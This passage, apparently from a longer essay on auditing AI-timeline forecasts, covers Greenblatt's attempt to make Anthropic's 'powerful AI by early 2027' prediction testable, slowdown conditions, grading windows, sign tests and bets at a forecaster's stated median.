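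The blogger titotal agreed with the objection and took it up with the institute. By 2 December the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had asked about votes because a later vote gives a vague question a definite answer and lets it reward accuracy. The correction will matter when the answers are scored. If 60% of the panel chooses "rapid" in 2030, the average forecast will have been 37 points too low. If the 23% were instead a probability, the same result would mean only that something fairly unlikely had happened.

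Readers could find the mistake because the institute had printed the exact question. When an institute doesn't print the question, an auditor should ask for the exact wording and treat the number as unscorable if the institute won't provide it.

### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research wrote *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which turned this forecast into something people could check.

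He first had to define the milestone. From Amodei's descriptions, he inferred that powerful AI could do AI research with virtually no human help, do nearly all the remote scientific work of most companies and laboratories, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. He read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year. If AI obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027, he will consider the prediction false.

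The probability was harder to determine because Anthropic wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but said in the submission itself that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt assumed that the company meant about 50%, while his own estimate was about 6%.

This assumption affects how much evidence the outcome would provide. If Anthropic meant 50%, a miss would favour Greenblatt by 1.9 to 1 (0.94 / 0.50), while a success would favour Anthropic by 8.3 to 1 (0.50 / 0.06). If it meant 25%, the ratios would be only 1.3 to 1 and 4.2 to 1. A miss alone would therefore be weak evidence against the company's judgement, as Greenblatt acknowledges.

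Greenblatt also wanted signs that would appear before July 2027. Amodei had given one in March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt thought this hadn't come true and was a poor measure anyway. AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code by then, but staff said it made them only 20–40% faster.

So he made his own timeline. He took the part of the *AI 2027* scenario that still lay ahead, which covered 27 months, and squeezed it into the 17 months to March 2027:

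| Date | Speed of research engineers with AI | Work AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks of an hour and a half |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | No longer needed | All research engineering |
| February 2027 | No longer needed | All AI research |

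Greenblatt expected progress to be three to four times slower than in this timeline, so that December 2026 would look like the timeline's March. He also said in advance that he would raise his 6% estimate to perhaps 15% if, by June, AI was making engineers three times as fast and usually finishing tasks of several weeks.

His probability was low for several reasons. METR's trend implied a 50% time horizon of only about 16 hours at the end of 2026, and he expected AI to do worse on a company's own work than on METR's tasks. He thought advances big enough to break such a trend happened about once a decade. Even if AI did automate engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 was less likely than not, because the remaining step could take years. He had more sympathy for the argument that AI had gone from barely programming on its own to doing it fairly well in 18 months,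 and might make the remaining progress in another 18.

### Where the prediction stands

Greenblatt's next estimate fell between the two paths. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI*, he estimated that AI was making research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast. That was below the timeline's 1.8 for March but already close to the 1.75 he had expected for December.

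In a survey the same month, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher average estimate for coding, about 4 times, which would put the company ahead of the timeline. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of this kind and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing. Still, an auditor who hadn't chosen a measure in advance could have used the lower figure to argue that Anthropic was behind schedule or the higher one to argue that it was ahead.

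METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is more favourable to the company's prediction. Greenblatt had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and he put the chance of a speed-up of more than ten times by the end of 2026 at 15%. Lifland and colleagues inferred the same 70% acceleration from METR's findings. If Greenblatt's conversion is right, Anthropic was close to the compressed timeline in the autumn. But the conversion is rough, AI may be helping with more than engineering, and METR's estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the measured pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included.

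As of early December 2026, the prediction is unresolved and seems more likely to fail than to come true. Even Lifland and colleagues give only a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, six months after Greenblatt's deadline. But 6% now looks too low. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt also raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%.

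Amodei's wording has become looser. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that powerful AI was likely if the trends behind recent progress continued for "a year or two longer", which means between mid-2027 and mid-2028. An auditor should record this as a new forecast and still score the old one in July.

It may be hard to tell in July whether the milestone has been reached. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Greenblatt may have been optimistic in expecting that a company's own employees, at least, could easily say whether AI had automated their research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers with extensive access to private data could say only that it was "plausible"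 that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR offers a useful example of how to handle secret evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment of its progress, but METR kept the right to disclose any redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Auditors can do the same, so that readers know which rulings they have to take on trust.

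### A condition added in August

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents had implied that its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention, but its members hadn't thought much about the issue, and some had assumed the opposite. The project then edited the documents to match the new condition.

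There is a good case for the change, because a forecast of what is technically possible helps people decide whether to slow AI down. But the change can also make a miss impossible to score. Suppose AI able to replace human researchers hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. A 2027 forecast was too early if development went ahead at full speed, and it doesn't apply if governments stopped development in March. If one company held back a model for three months, the answer is less clear, because almost any voluntary delay could excuse the miss under the August wording. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" instead, which is narrower, but honest judges could still disagree about what counts as "substantial".

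The condition could easily fail. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in the same post, and CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei saying, "We need to slow down."

A condition such as "if there is no slowdown" excuses only dates that were too early. If AI reaches a milestone before the median date despite a slowdown, the date was still too late, but if AI misses the date, the forecaster can blame the slowdown. In a balanced set of 20 forecasts, ten prove too early and ten too late. If slowdowns excuse five of the early ones, the record will show ten dates that were too late and five that were too early.

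If people deliberately slow AI development, the auditor can still use some of the evidence by scoring the forecasts on the day the slowdown began, comparing the number of milestones reached by then with the number expected. This method is imperfect because people are most likely to slow AI down when a milestone looks close. The slowdown would then prevent milestones that were about to happen, making balanced forecasts look too early.

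It is better to define a slowdown beforehand, for example as a law or agreement that cuts the leading company's computing power for training by at least half for six months.

An archive of old versions also helps prevent forecasters from applying a new condition to old forecasts after the fact. The project's forecasts from before August, for example, used the older, vaguer condition. Lifland and colleagues link to a saved copy of Kokotajlo's forecast dated 16 August, so readers can see what the November forecast replaced. Kokotajlo and colleagues also dated the note about their modal year that they added to *AI 2027* in November 2025. Astral Codex Ten had made the same point the day *AI 2027* was published, so an auditor can confirm that they didn't invent it later as an excuse. If a forecaster keeps no archive, anyone can save her pages to a public one before she changes them.

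### How long to wait before grading

The State of AI Report gives each of its predictions about a year to come true. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Its 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model also came true, but after its deadline. The report concluded that its misses had more to do with timing than direction.

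An audit of timelines tests timing, so these verdicts should stand. But the auditor should also record when each missed prediction came true, because "about four years instead of one" shows how early the date was, while "miss" shows only that it was too early. Todd did something similar with company leaders' six-month predictions. The auditor has to follow every miss, including those that never come true. Almost any prediction of technical progress eventually becomes a hit if it has no deadline, so it is best to choose a few windows in advance, such as one, two and four years.

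The scoring of partial successes leaves just as much room for choice. The writers graded five of their ten predictions from 2025 as partial successes, so their success rate is 20% if a partial success counts for nothing, 45% if it counts for half and 70% if it counts in full. In the previous seven years, only eight of 59 predictions were partial successes, so the choice affected the rate much less.

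### Reporting what the sample could not detect

The scoring plan should also name the test. The sign test suits fixed-date questions that have resolved, a comparison of observed and expected numbers suits milestones still outstanding, and the average revision suits a series of probabilities for one event. An auditor who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level on a balanced forecaster has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The report should therefore list every test, including any that found nothing.

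Suppose that 12 of a forecaster's dates can be scored and eight were too late. Balanced forecasts would produce a split at least this uneven 39% of the time, so the audit finds no evidence of a lean. This is only weak evidence that her forecasts are balanced, because the 95% confidence interval for the long-run share of her dates that are too late runs from 35% to 90%. With 12 forecasts, the sign test has an 80% chance of detecting a lean only if about 87% of her dates fall on one side. The auditor should report the interval and the 87% threshold with the result, along with the number of forecasts that were still open or too vague to score.

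### Bets at the stated median

An audit tests what a forecaster said, which may not be what she believes. A bet can help check whether the two match. If 2035 is her median, she should be willing to offer an even-money bet on whether AI will reach the milestone by then, and let the other person choose the side. If she insists on betting that it will come later, her real median is probably later than 2035.

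The forecaster may also have good reasons to refuse a bet. Suppose each side hands $1,000 to a third party, who holds it without interest and pays the winner after ten years. At 4% a year, $1,000 would have grown to $1,480 elsewhere. The winner gets $2,000, so a bettor should be at least 74% confident of winning before accepting. Putting the stakes in an investment fund solves this. If both people keep their money until the bet is settled, they have to trust each other. A bettor who sees a 20% chance that the other person won't pay after losing needs to be about 56% confident of winning.

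If the believer worries that money will be worth less after AGI, the sceptic can pay first. He gives the believer $1,000 now, and she pays back $2,000 plus interest if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline. She can spend the money while it is still useful, but he bears the whole risk that she won't repay it.

Someone who offers to bet against anyone will also attract people who know more than she does, which is another honest reason to decline to bet. A company leader, however, may be willing to lose $1,000 for the publicity. A large bet is decent evidence of sincerity, but a refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. Neither shows that the date is balanced, since people can sincerely believe a date that is far too early or too late.

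### Should informal forecasts face an audit?

Many forecasts are casual remarks, and some people think it unfair to hold them to this standard. Greenblatt called his revised probabilities "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift when he thinks about them more. Scoring such numbers to the nearest point treats them as more precise than he intended. Audits may also discourage specific forecasts, since companies may prefer to say "soon" if naming a year leads to years of scrutiny. As far as Greenblatt knew, Anthropic was the only AI company with an official date for AGI, and he gave it some credit for making a prediction at all.

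The standard applies to claims about a forecasting record. Someone who casually guesses a date doesn't need to keep a record of it. But if she later says that her forecasts have been balanced, or a critic says that they are always too early, whoever makes the claim needs evidence for it. Anthropic's prediction was not casual, since the company made it in advice to a government. The minimum is also easy to meet, because one sentence can state the milestone, date, probability and condition: "I think there's a 50% chance that AI can do all my work by the end of 2032, if nobody slows it down."

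The worry about discouraging specific forecasts is harder to answer, because only specific forecasts can fail. Auditors can reduce the penalty for being specific by reporting how much of each forecaster's record they could score. A forecaster with six misses in twelve testable predictions then compares well with one whose twelve predictions had no misses only because they were all too vague to test.
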